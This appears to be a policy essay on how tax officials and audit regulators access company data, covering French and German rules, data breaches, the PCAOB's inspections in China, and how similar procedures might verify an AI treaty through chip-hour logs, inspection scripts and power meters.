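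A tribunal in Dijon cancelled the tax, an appeal court in Lyon restored it, and the Conseil d'Etat agreed with the appeal court. The Conseil found that the authority had broken the law by keeping the files, but that parliament had meant the rule to stop officials from basing later taxes on old files. Keeping the files could therefore invalidate a later tax bill based on them, but not a bill that officials had prepared while they were still entitled to use them.

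The ruling makes sense as tax law, since an official forgetting to return a disc has no bearing on whether the two provisions were deductible. But the company got nothing for the breach. In *Transferts des fichiers informatisés et contrôle fiscal*, Foissac objects that the ruling ignores the protection companies might expect for their data, and he calls the newer duty to destroy files unverifiable. The duty would be stronger with its own sanction, such as a fixed payment to the company, because courts are reluctant to cancel a correct tax bill over a mishandled file.

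### Company data on German laptops

The German rules are stricter about how data leave the company but looser about how long officials keep them. Under the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Grundsätze zur ordnungsmäßigen Führung und Aufbewahrung von Büchern, Aufzeichnungen und Unterlagen* (2024), which adapted the GoBD, the company hands over its data on a disc or similar medium, or uploads them to an exchange platform that the authority has opened. Officials may not download data or copy existing backups themselves, so the company prepares every extract and knows exactly what has left.

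Once the tax assessment is final, German officials must delete the data, including any on their laptops, and return any discs. If an assessment from March 2026 led to a court case that ended in 2030, they could keep the files until then and rerun the analysis whenever the company raised a new argument. French officials would have had to destroy the files before tax collection began.

Large disputes can last much longer. In October 2023, Microsoft disclosed that the IRS was seeking $28.9 billion in extra tax for 2004 to 2013, and said it would contest the claim. Under a rule like Germany's, officials could keep the records in such a case for well over a decade, and the risk that someone loses or steals them grows with each year.

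IDSt's *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2021/514* (2022), comments on the German bill by an institute for digital tax law, proposed that officials keep only the data they need on a laptop, and only while they need it. The bill required up-to-date protection of laptops against unauthorised access, but IDSt considered this insufficient because officials would be carrying more and more data. A single accounting system can produce several gigabytes for each year under inspection. The ministry's letter contains no such limit on laptop data. The proposal seems reasonable, since a central server could hold the rest and a thief would get less from a stolen laptop.

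### Secrecy duties of officials and auditors

As long as the copies exist, the company relies on the people who can read them to keep them confidential. Tax officials have a legal duty of secrecy, while auditors' duties come mainly from professional rules and their contracts.

| Inspector | Main source of the duty | Penalty for deliberate disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| US tax official | Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code | Up to five years in prison |
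| German tax official | Section 30 of the Fiscal Code | Up to two years in prison, or a fine |
| French tax official | Article L103 of the tax procedure code | Up to one year in prison and a fine of €15,000 |
| Financial auditor | Professional code and contract with the company | Professional discipline and damages; also a crime in some countries, including France and Germany |

Section 6103 makes tax returns and "return information" confidential. Return information includes almost anything the IRS receives or produces about a taxpayer's liability, even the fact that it is examining a company. An official who looks at a file out of curiosity commits a separate offence, even without telling anyone, and faces up to one year in prison. The taxpayer can also sue for $1,000 per unlawful disclosure or its actual loss, whichever is greater.

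Tax secrecy has exceptions. Section 6103 lists many, including disclosures to state tax authorities. In France, according to BOFiP (2019), tax officials can in principle invoke secrecy even against courts and judicial authorities, but the law allows some disclosures to them. In Norway's *Bernh Larsen* case, even the sealed backup tape reached the police. A company should therefore assume that files it gives to tax officials may reach other parts of the state.

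Auditors may not use a client's information for their own benefit, or disclose it without permission unless they have a legal or professional right or duty to do so. Both restrictions continue after the audit ends. The contract, usually an engagement letter, can add rules on where the auditor stores data and who may see it. A company can negotiate these terms with an auditor but not with a tax official.

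But a company cannot make its auditor delete everything. American auditors of listed companies must keep their audit documentation for seven years, and destroying it early can be a crime. Auditors must be able to show later how they reached their opinion, and regulators inspect their files. Congress tightened these rules after Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron. The company can still ask the auditor to keep the 45 exceptions and the script, and to delete the full order file once the auditor no longer needs it.

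### Outside contractors

Tax authorities also hire outsiders, whose other clients may include the company's competitors. Section 6103 lets the IRS share tax information with contractors who help it administer taxes, and those contractors face the same criminal penalties.

In 2014, the IRS hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel for about $2.2 million to help examine Microsoft's transfer prices. The US Treasury soon issued a rule that let contractors take part in questioning witnesses. Microsoft objected to the firm's role when the IRS asked a court to enforce its summonses. In 2015, a federal judge in Seattle enforced them but was troubled by how deeply a private law firm was involved.

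Congress responded in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019 with two limits:

- The IRS may give a contractor the records it obtains in an examination only if the contractor needs them for the sole purpose of providing expert evaluation and assistance.
- Only employees of the IRS or its legal office may question a witness under oath on the agency's behalf.

"Expert assistance" could still cover a great deal. A 2020 Treasury rule is more specific and generally bars the IRS from hiring outside lawyers for this work, with exceptions for specialists in fields such as foreign law. The limits can put the IRS at a disadvantage, because a company like Microsoft can afford the best transfer-pricing experts and the IRS may need some of its own. But outside lawyers, like the source-code experts under section 7612, take what they have learned to their next client.

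### Three data losses

An authority can protect a company's data by collecting less of it, controlling how people use what it has, and punishing those who disclose it. Three well-known data losses show how each protection can fail.

In 2007, the National Audit Office, which audits British government accounts, wanted to check a sample of child benefit payments made by the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). It needed a list of all the claims so that HMRC could not influence the choice of sample, but it did not need every column. In March, it asked HMRC to leave out addresses, bank details and information about parents. HMRC sent the full records, partly because it did not want to pay its computer contractor for extra filtering, and did the same when the auditors needed data again in October.

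A junior official sent two discs unregistered through HMRC's internal post, which a courier firm ran. The discs were password-protected but not encrypted. They held the records of 25 million people in 7.25 million families, including names, addresses, dates of birth, national insurance numbers and, in many cases, bank details. The discs never arrived, and nobody has found them. HMRC then sent a second set by registered post, which arrived.

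Kieran Poynter, the accountant who led the official review, reported in June 2008 that the loss was "entirely avoidable". He blamed the institution more than the official, because managers had not made information security a priority and responsibility for it was unclear. A separate inquiry by the police complaints commission found no misconduct or crime by staff. Threatening punishment could not have helped, because nobody meant to disclose anything. Removing a few columns would have made the loss much less serious, and encryption would have made the discs useless to anyone who found them.

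In the Bulgarian case, an outside hacker sent journalists links to files from the National Revenue Agency in July 2019. The files contained data on about 4.1 million living people and almost two million dead people, in a country of about seven million. According to officials, the attacker got in through an online service for reclaiming VAT paid abroad. Bulgaria's data protection commission found that the agency had not taken adequate security measures and fined it 5.1 million leva, about €2.6 million.

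The agency's main failure was in controlling how the data was used, because someone who broke into one minor service could reach files on most of the population. The number of dead people in the leaked files suggests that the agency also kept more old data within reach than it needed to. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in a case about this breach that a person's fear of future misuse can count as damage. People whose data leaked may therefore be entitled to compensation, but they have to prove in court that their fear is well founded.

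Charles Littlejohn, who worked on IRS systems for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, had permission to use the data he leaked. According to the US Department of Justice, he searched for Donald Trump's tax returns with broad queries to hide what he was looking for. He avoided the IRS's checks on large downloads by uploading the data to a private website. He gave Trump's returns to the New York Times and later gave ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, data on thousands of the wealthiest Americans. The IRS has since notified more than 400,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses, that his disclosures included their information.

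Littlejohn pleaded guilty in 2023 and received the maximum sentence of five years in January 2024, more than three years after the first articles appeared. The limits Congress set after the Microsoft audit would not have stopped him, because they cover records from examinations and he took filed tax returns. A limit on the number of taxpayers per query, or a rule that a second person approve broad searches, might have stopped him.

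| Case | Collecting less | Controlling use | Punishing disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC, 2007 | Failed: HMRC sent columns the auditors did not want | Failed: unencrypted discs, unregistered post | Irrelevant: the loss was an accident |
| Bulgaria, 2019 | Probably weak: large amounts of old data | Failed: a minor online service led to the files | Did not deter the hacker |
| Littlejohn | Little scope: the IRS needs the returns | Failed: broad searches and an unnoticed upload | Did not deter him; the sentence came after publication |

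Controlling use failed in all three cases, but three cases are too few to show how often each protection fails. None involved files that officials had copied while inspecting a company. The cases also became public because they affected so many people. If an official's copy of one wholesaler's price list reached a competitor, the wholesaler might lose customers without ever learning why.

### Why companies cannot check that copies are gone

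An official who receives the wholesaler's order file may put it on a server, copy it to a laptop, match it with the invoices and email part of it to a colleague. The server's automatic backup may save another copy every night. By the end of the inspection, even an honest official may not know where all the copies are.

The company cannot verify deletion by searching the authority's computers, because they also hold other companies' secrets. Hashes can show that two files are identical, but not that no other copy exists. A signed certificate of deletion makes lying riskier, but the official who signs it may not know about every backup.

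An independent auditor could examine the authority's storage and deletion logs on behalf of all the companies the authority inspects. The authority could also encrypt each company's files with a separate key and destroy the key afterwards, which would make even forgotten backups unreadable. Any decrypted copy saved elsewhere would still be readable, and the company would have to take the authority's or the auditor's word that the key was gone.

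Penalties give officials a reason to be careful, but they apply only if someone discovers the leak and can trace it. Even a prison sentence for the official does not undo the harm. While the authority can correct a tax miscalculation by refunding the wholesaler with interest, a competitor that learns what each customer pays can undercut the wholesaler for years. Damages could cover some of the lost profit, but the wholesaler would have to prove which customers left because of the leak.

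## Inspecting across borders

A French official who wants a wholesaler's order file can threaten the wholesaler with an estimated tax bill, and the wholesaler can challenge the official in a French court. These options are of little use when the wholesaler and the file are in another country. Officials have no powers of their own abroad, and the wholesaler's government will find it hard to prosecute an official who leaks the wholesaler's prices after going home. States therefore have to agree when to admit each other's inspectors. Tax authorities have done this through treaties and EU law. The United States got its audit inspectors into China only after threatening to shut Chinese companies out of its stock markets.

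### Visiting officials under the tax convention

The OECD and the Council of Europe drew up the *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* in 1988 and amended it in 2010. About 150 countries and territories take part. Most of the treaty is about sending information from one tax authority to another, but Article 9 covers visits by tax officials to other countries.

Suppose Norway is auditing an importer that may have exaggerated what it paid a Dutch wholesaler. Norway can ask the Netherlands to let a Norwegian official attend the relevant part of a Dutch examination of the wholesaler. The Dutch authority can refuse, but it has to explain why. A country can also declare that, as a general rule, it does not accept such visits.

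If the Dutch authority agrees, it tells Norway when and where the examination will take place, who will carry it out and what conditions apply. Dutch officials make every decision about how to conduct it. The treaty only allows the Norwegian official to be present, so any permission to question the wholesaler's staff must come from the Dutch conditions. The treaty does not require the wholesaler's consent, though the Dutch could make it a condition.

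Even a visitor who only watches can be useful. When the Dutch officials search the 60,000 orders for the importer's name, the Norwegian visitor may recognise a second company that belongs to the same owner and suggest adding it to the script. The same exchange could take months by letter.

Under Article 22, Norway must keep the information as secret as information it collects under its own law and respect any data protection safeguards the Netherlands specifies. Only people and courts concerned with taxes may use it, though they may disclose it in public hearings. Norway needs Dutch permission to use it for anything else or pass it to a third country. The Netherlands may withhold information that would disclose a trade secret, although domestic tax officials can usually demand such information.

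The safety of the wholesaler's secrets still depends on the security of the Norwegian tax authority's computers. If a partner is careless with information, a state's main remedy is to stop sending it any. In autumn 2019, a few months after the hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, Switzerland accepted bank account data from Bulgaria but sent none back, because Bulgaria did not yet meet international standards for data security.

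### Joint audits in the European Union

In a joint audit, officials from two or more states examine a company together. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2021/514* (2021), known as DAC7, created a common legal framework for joint audits in Article 12a. According to Englisch and Cicin-Sain's *Joint audits under the new DAC 7* (2021), earlier drafts drew attention mostly for their new reporting duties for digital platforms. Member states had to apply the joint audit rules from the start of 2024.

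A joint audit can also spare companies from being taxed twice on the same profit. Suppose a German company sells machines to its French sister company for €100 million. German officials think an independent buyer would have paid €120 million, so they add €20 million to the German company's profit. If French officials do not accept the higher price, they will not reduce the French company's profit, and both countries will tax the same €20 million. At a tax rate of 25%, this costs the group an extra €5 million. If the two authorities examine the sale together and agree on €110 million, Germany adds €10 million to the German company's profit and France subtracts €10 million from the French company's.

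An authority that receives a request for a joint audit has 60 days to reply and may refuse "on justified grounds". It has less freedom to refuse than the Dutch have under the convention, because it needs a good reason. But the article does not list which grounds are justified, so a reluctant authority has some room to decline.

Each part of the audit follows the law of the state where it takes place, and that state appoints someone to supervise it. Visiting officials may interview people and examine records together with their hosts, subject to the host state's procedures, but they may not use powers they lack at home. German officials can choose the access mode and French officials cannot, so on a strict reading, a German official in Munich would have to demand the copy of the order file. The French visitor could then help to examine it.

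The authorities must try to agree on the facts and the tax due, and they must write a final report. Each state takes the agreed points into account in its own tax decisions, but it can still issue a separate tax bill on any point where the authorities disagree. The company gets a copy of the report within 60 days and can appeal under national law. During the audit, it has the same rights as if only local officials were present.

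EU companies also have courts that both states accept. Luxembourg fined a company called Berlioz for answering only part of a request for information that came from France. In 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that Berlioz could challenge the fine in Luxembourg, and that the judge could check whether the information was plainly irrelevant to the French inquiry. If the two states had no common court, a company would depend on its own government to object.

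It is too early to judge joint audits under DAC7 by their results. An audit of a multinational can take years, and an appeal can add several more, so few cases from 2024 can have finished. The rules may also change, because in June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the whole directive on tax cooperation (European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026)).

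### Chinese audit papers and US inspectors

The dispute between the United States and China concerned audits of private companies. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspects accounting firms in more than 50 countries and territories if they audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers to check whether the evidence supports the audit opinion.

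For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly by invoking state secrets laws (DLA Piper, 2022). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China Hong Kong Determinations* quotes the PCAOB as saying that China insisted on reviewing audit papers before the inspectors saw them, and would give access only under a cooperation agreement. The PCAOB had made such agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, but could not reach a workable one with China.

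The Chinese demand resembled the German company's right to sort its own emails, except that a government would have done the sorting. The inspectors would not have known what the government had removed, and it owned some of the companies whose audits they most wanted to check.

Accounting firms could not satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. In 2014, a judge at the SEC, the US securities regulator, ordered a six-month suspension of the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for not handing over working papers. The firms argued that Chinese law forbade them from doing so. The suspension never took effect. The firms settled in 2015 by paying $500,000 each, but penalizing them did not change China's policy.

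### The threat of delisting

In April 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had apparently invented about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority was preventing it from fully inspecting auditors, and required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if, for three years in a row, the company used an auditor that the PCAOB could not inspect.

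The PCAOB made its first such finding about mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. Affected companies would therefore have faced a ban in 2024, after the 2021 to 2023 financial years. *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Yu and Heavey, 2022) put the number at risk at around 200, including the online retailer Alibaba.

In August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator (the CSRC) and finance ministry. It consisted of a general statement and two protocols, one for inspections and one for investigations, according to SEC's *Statement of Protocol*. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement sets out three conditions for complete access:

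1. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors can see complete working papers and keep information as needed.
3. It can directly interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

China described the same agreement differently. According to the CSRC's announcement, the Americans would receive papers through the Chinese regulators, and Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. The two accounts are compatible if the Chinese regulators only deliver papers and attend interviews, but not if they also decide which papers to deliver. The PCAOB therefore treated the agreement as a promise it still had to test.

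### The first inspections

The PCAOB's December *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes the test, in which more than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. Both firms learned they had been selected only after the agreement was signed.

The PCAOB deliberately chose from the kinds of audits China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It started with five audits and added three during the inspection, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. Adding audits is useful because a firm that has prepared only the files on the original list may have trouble hiding problems in the others.

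The inspectors also tested whether they could take documents away. They requested one batch halfway through the fieldwork, so that they would still be there to find out if China withheld it, and another at the end. Both arrived on time. The CSRC arranged for the witnesses to appear, and the PCAOB reports that the Chinese authorities did not withhold or redact anything.

On 15 December 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding. Two weeks later, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so any new obstruction would lead to delisting sooner.

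The sample was a sensible test of access, since a government that opens its most sensitive files has little reason to close the rest. It was less informative about whether the papers were complete, because the inspectors could see that no pages were blacked out but would have found it harder to notice one that a firm had left out. In a statement reproduced by CCH, the SEC's chair said that the firms still had to improve the quality of their audits and that China would have to keep giving access in later years.

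The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, supported the point about quality. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In those audits, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The number of failures also makes it less likely that the firms had cleaned up their papers for the inspectors, though the worst papers could still have been missing.

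### Personal data and claimed state secrets

The two sides let inspectors read personal data but not keep copies of it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* describes "view only" procedures, under which inspectors could read sensitive information, such as personal data, without redactions. For example, an inspector checking how an auditor tested a payroll could see the employees' names and identity numbers but not copy them.

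This is a reasonable compromise when the inspector only needs to confirm that the auditor did the work. It works less well if the payroll contains invented employees, because the inspector then needs evidence strong enough for a disciplinary case, and notes are weaker evidence than the list itself. The agreement's term allowing inspectors to keep information "as needed" may cover the list, but neither side published the text when they signed it.

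How state secrets were handled is less clear. The PCAOB reports that it saw everything it requested in 2022, so the Chinese authorities evidently did not use secrecy to refuse a request that year. But the working papers may never have contained state secrets. Under rules that China revised in February 2023, a company needs official approval before it gives its auditor documents containing state secrets, so an inspector can read the auditor's complete file without seeing documents the company withheld.

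Companies could also leave the American market. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of the listing. Delisting meant that the PCAOB would not be able to inspect their future audits.

### The agreement in 2025 and 2026

In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, PCAOB board member George Botic said the regulator was in its fourth year of inspecting firms in China and Hong Kong. He said it had reported critical findings at every firm it inspected and had settled disciplinary cases against some of them.

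Botic said a newer concern was that most of the roughly 70 mainland Chinese companies that had listed in the United States so far that year used auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect an auditor in New York without Chinese permission, but that auditor may know less about its client and may rely on others to do the work in China. Botic said the PCAOB would look closely at these audits.

American officials have since become more suspicious. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chair told a Senate committee in February that new PCAOB members would look into how robust the access was. In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first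 visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement, and that the American side still regards continued complete access as the key to cooperation. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the visit as part of an effort to sustain the agreement.

The location is a small sign of progress, because the first inspections took place in Hong Kong and National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* had argued that letting inspectors visit the mainland would remain important for the system to work.

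### Papers instead of live systems

The PCAOB's inspectors read the accounting firms' papers and did not run scripts on the systems of Alibaba or any other audited company. If an auditor had used the script for late invoices on a company's 60,000 orders, the papers might contain the script, the control totals and the 45 exceptions. The inspector could check whether the auditor had followed up each exception, but could not search the orders for anything the auditor had missed.

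According to the Congressional Research Service, the CSRC stressed that the inspections covered auditors and not the listed companies. The Service suggests that China might try to limit access to information about those companies. The proposed AI inspections would have foreign inspectors query a company's own records, which is considerably more access than China conceded in 2022.

### Why states let foreign inspectors in

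Under the tax convention, states cooperate mainly because they want the same help in return. If the Netherlands turns away a Norwegian official this year, Norway may be less helpful when the Dutch want to visit an Oslo company next year. Reciprocity works best between states that need similar favours from each other, and a state that expects to gain little can refuse without a penalty. In the EU, shared law also requires states to justify a refusal, courts can settle disputes, and companies that want to avoid double taxation have a reason to cooperate.

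The agreement between the United States and China was also formally reciprocal. According to the CSRC, each side could inspect accounting firms in the other's territory. But this right was of little use to China, because hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China.

Access to American investors was worth much more. Years of negotiation had failed before Congress passed the delisting law. China began helping with the PCAOB's document requests within four months of the first finding against it, and signed the agreement four months after that. The PCAOB credits the law, and although it has an interest in praising a power that Congress gave it, the timing supports its explanation. Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022) quotes the CSRC, which instead attributed the PCAOB's decision to "professional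 and regulatory considerations" and spoke of mutual respect and trust.

The threat of delisting was effective because it fell on companies that the Chinese government wanted to keep in the American market, whereas the earlier case against the accounting firms had threatened only their right to do certain work. A smaller country could not have made the same threat, since few foreign companies depend on its stock exchange. Carrying out the threat would also have hurt the United States, because American investors held shares in the companies.

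## Applying the procedures to an AI developer

Proposals for verifying an AI treaty mostly start with computer chips, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips for several months, and a building full of machines is much harder to hide than an idea. Under these proposals, a site's operator would have to account for all its processing time, roughly as a company accounts for its money in an audit. The proposals are less specific about how an inspector would get this information from the developer's records. Tax and audit practice can supply many of the missing steps.

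### What the proposals ask inspectors to check

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into checking four claims. The first two are that the site produced its models and their outputs as declared, and that these have the properties the rules require. The other two are that all chip use at known data centres has been accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat would choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so one weak check undermines the whole inspection. They suggest six largely independent ways of checking: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence.

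*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure closer to an audit. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, which inspectors check. The site then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left over for a violation. To check an entry, inspectors could rerun part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust. Another option, which would not require access to the code, is to limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group could answer users' questions but not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

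*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The draft agreement would also ban certain research and enforce that ban through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers.

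*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national rules. The largest data centres would send auditors detailed, anonymised usage reports, and the findings of later inspections would have to match them. This resembles regular SAF-T filing and has the same drawback of collecting data on every site.

The summaries of both verification studies describe what an inspector should be able to conclude but specify no log fields or queries. Baker and colleagues list much of the analysis as unsolved. For example, researchers still need a way to tell from the traffic between chips whether a site ran only the job it declared. Under the draft agreement, verification is coordinated by a technical body, which would presumably have to write the scripts.

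### Half a million missing chip-hours

Suppose a treaty covers a site with 10,000 H100 chips, and an inspector checks one 30-day month:

- Capacity: 10,000 chips × 720 hours = 7,200,000 chip-hours
- Explained by job records: 6,700,000 chip-hours
- Unexplained: 500,000 chip-hours, or 6.9%

The gap equals 694 chips working unrecorded all month, or the whole site for 50 hours. If a chip averages 400 trillion operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, and the missing time would be enough for 7.2 × 10²³. That is 72 times the level at which the draft agreement requires approval and almost three-quarters of the level at which it bans training, so two such months would be enough for a banned run.

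The lower level corresponds to about 7,000 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the site's monthly total. To rule out an unapproved run of that size, the inspector would have to account for 99.9% of the site's chip-hours, a much stricter standard than a financial auditor's.

The capacity figure is a useful control total only if someone other than the developer has also counted the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count them on site and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

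### The log and the access mode

The treaty would need to define a standard log years before the first inspection. It could have one row for each hour that a chip spends on a job:

| Field | Definition | Use in the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| chip_id | Serial number from the inspectors' own count | Exposes chips that do not exist |
| hour | Hour in which the chip ran the job, regardless of when someone submitted it | Prevents two readings of "start time" |
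| job_number | Consecutive number, never reused | Shows a gap if someone deletes a job |
| project_code | Project in the research plan on file with the inspectorate | Connects the job to a declared purpose |
| submitted_by | Code for a person or an AI agent | Helps to identify automated research |
| program_hash | Hash of the program that ran | Identifies a program without disclosing it |
| status | Finished, stopped or failed | Includes failed jobs, which also use chips |

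A rival could learn a lot about what the developer is working on from this log's 6.7 million rows, even though they contain no model weights, training data or experimental results. The inspector should therefore not take a copy away, but should not leave the developer to run the query alone either.

The most suitable access mode resembles the French one in which officials work at the company. The developer copies the log onto an offline computer at the site, and the inspector brings the script. Both sides sign a record of the hashes of the log and the script. A second copy of the log stays at the site in an envelope that both have sealed, so that they can repeat the analysis if they disagree.

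### A script that misses the largest gap

Large training runs generally use many chips at once, so the inspector might look for hours in which more than 1,000 chips have no recorded job:

```
SELECT hour,
       10000 - COUNT(DISTINCT chip_id) AS unexplained
FROM   chip_use
GROUP  BY hour
HAVING 10000 - COUNT(DISTINCT chip_id) > 1000
```

The script counts each chip once per hour, so the developer cannot fill a gap by listing the same chip under two jobs. Before running it, the two sides test it on an invented three-hour log. All 10,000 chips have a job in the first hour, 8,000 do in the second, and none do in the third. The script flags the second hour but misses the third, which has the largest gap, because the log has no rows for that hour and the database therefore has nothing to group.

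The inspector corrects this by starting from a separate list of all 720 hours:

```
SELECT h.hour,
       10000 - COUNT(DISTINCT u.chip_id) AS unexplained
FROM   hours h
LEFT   JOIN chip_use u ON u.hour = h.hour
GROUP  BY h.hour
HAVING 10000 - COUNT(DISTINCT u.chip_id) > 1000
```

This version flags both hours. The developer's staff can read it in a few minutes and confirm that it will not copy project codes or hashes into the result.

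Suppose the result file for the real month has 60 rows, each giving an hour and a number of chips. The rows add up to 380,000 chip-hours. The other 120,000 chip-hours are spread over the remaining 660 hours, at about 180 chips an hour, which is too few for the script to flag.

### The developer's answer

The developer now has a chance to explain the 60 hours. The inspector also asks about the 120,000 chip-hours that the script did not flag.

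| Gap | Chip-hours | Developer's explanation | Evidence from outside the log | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 chips for 20 hours | 200,000 | The site shut down for a cooling repair | The electricity supplier's readings | Accepted |
| 4,500 chips for 40 hours | 180,000 | A declared job ran, but the logging program had failed | A random part of the job, repeated in a trusted data centre | Accepted if the results match |
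| About 180 chips in each remaining hour | 120,000 | The chips were broken or waiting for work | Power readings for a sample of chips and hours | Partly open |

The first two explanations would account for three-quarters of the missing time, but the remaining 120,000 chip-hours are enough for 17 training runs at the approval level. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at distributing one training run over many small groups of chips, so the inspector cannot dismiss this time just because it is scattered.

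If the developer disputes a finding, the two sides can open the sealed copy and run the script again, perhaps in front of an expert they chose in advance. They also need a deadline, because at half a million unexplained chip-hours a month, a year-long dispute would allow 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than eight times the banned level. The treaty could require the site to switch off the disputed chips, or let inspectors watch them, until the expert decides.

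### No double entry, but a power meter

Unlike a hidden sale, an internal computing job usually leaves no records with a customer or a bank. Deleting the job's rows leaves a gap, but a developer can avoid this by replacing them with rows for an invented "software test", and the script will then return an empty result.

An electricity meter is one of the few independent sources. Suppose a busy chip uses 600 watts and an idle one 100. The site's chips would use 4,070 megawatt-hours in the month if the 500,000 unexplained chip-hours were idle, and 4,320, about 6% more, if they were busy. A good meter can easily measure this difference, but the inspector also has to know how much electricity the declared jobs should have used. If that estimate could be wrong by 5%, or about 200 megawatt-hours, the inspector could tell little from the monthly total about whether the unexplained hours were idle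 or busy.

Hourly readings from each rack of chips would be more useful. A rack that the log shows as idle should use about 100 watts per chip, whatever the rest of the site is doing. But the meter doesn't show what a busy chip is working on. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify jobs by power use when a state is trying to deceive the inspector, but they think it may be feasible if inspectors can see the code temporarily and so learn what each type of job looks like on a meter.

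An inspector can catch false labels by rerunning declared jobs. Suppose the developer has disguised all 500,000 chip-hours as ordinary work, and the inspector reruns 50 random pieces of the log. If a rerun always exposes a false label, the inspector has a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the developer has disguised only the 7,000 chip-hours needed for a run at the approval level, the chance falls to 5%.

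### Deciding what counts as automated research

A limit on automated AI research would also require inspectors to sort jobs by purpose. Suppose an AI agent proposes 50 experiments, a researcher approves the list, and other agents write the code, run the experiments and report the results. The developer might call this human research with AI assistance, and two honest inspectors could disagree about whether that is right.

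A treaty could reduce disagreement over what counts as automated research by including a definition that a script can apply. For example, a job might count if an AI agent submitted it, it trains or changes a model, and no named person approved that particular experiment. If the logs had extra fields showing whether a job trains or changes a model and who approved the experiment, the script could add up the chip-hours used for automated research.

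The developer could defeat this definition by having one employee approve 400 experiments a day. The inspector might then search for people with an unusual number of approvals:

```
SELECT approved_by, approval_date, COUNT(*) AS approvals
FROM   jobs
GROUP  BY approved_by, approval_date
HAVING COUNT(*) > 100
```

Someone who approves 400 experiments in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. An inspector can use this figure to decide whom to interview, though it does not prove that the approvals are a formality. The draft agreement relies on interviews and whistleblowers, which makes sense here because a script can only count what people have already classified.

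### Secrets in a short result

Even from a result file of 60 rows, a rival could learn when the site's cooling failed and that one job used 4,500 chips for 40 hours. A list of chip-hours by project would disclose far more, because it would show where the developer is investing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive, and a chip-hour inspection depends on this kind of information.

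The inspector could accept coarser results, such as a total rounded to the nearest 100,000 chip-hours, or only whether the unexplained time exceeds a limit. But rounding could hide up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough for seven runs at the approval level.

Coarse answers protect the developer only if the treaty also limits the number of questions. An inspector could ask whether the unexplained time is above or below 3.6 million chip-hours, halve the range after each answer, and narrow the figure to within about 7,000 chip-hours in ten questions. The developer should therefore review each new script together with all the earlier ones, because their combined results may disclose more than each result does alone.

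### Chips that attest which program ran

The inspector's script runs on the developer's computer, so the inspector needs evidence that the computer ran it unaltered. Some chips can provide this evidence, which is called attestation. As a program loads, the chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a built-in key. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the one on the signed record. AI chips could attest every job in the same way, so that the program_hash field would come from the chip instead of the developer.

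Nvidia already offers a related feature, confidential computing, on its AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe how it could ensure that only code approved by both sides runs, without giving either side access to the other's sensitive data. They cautioned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

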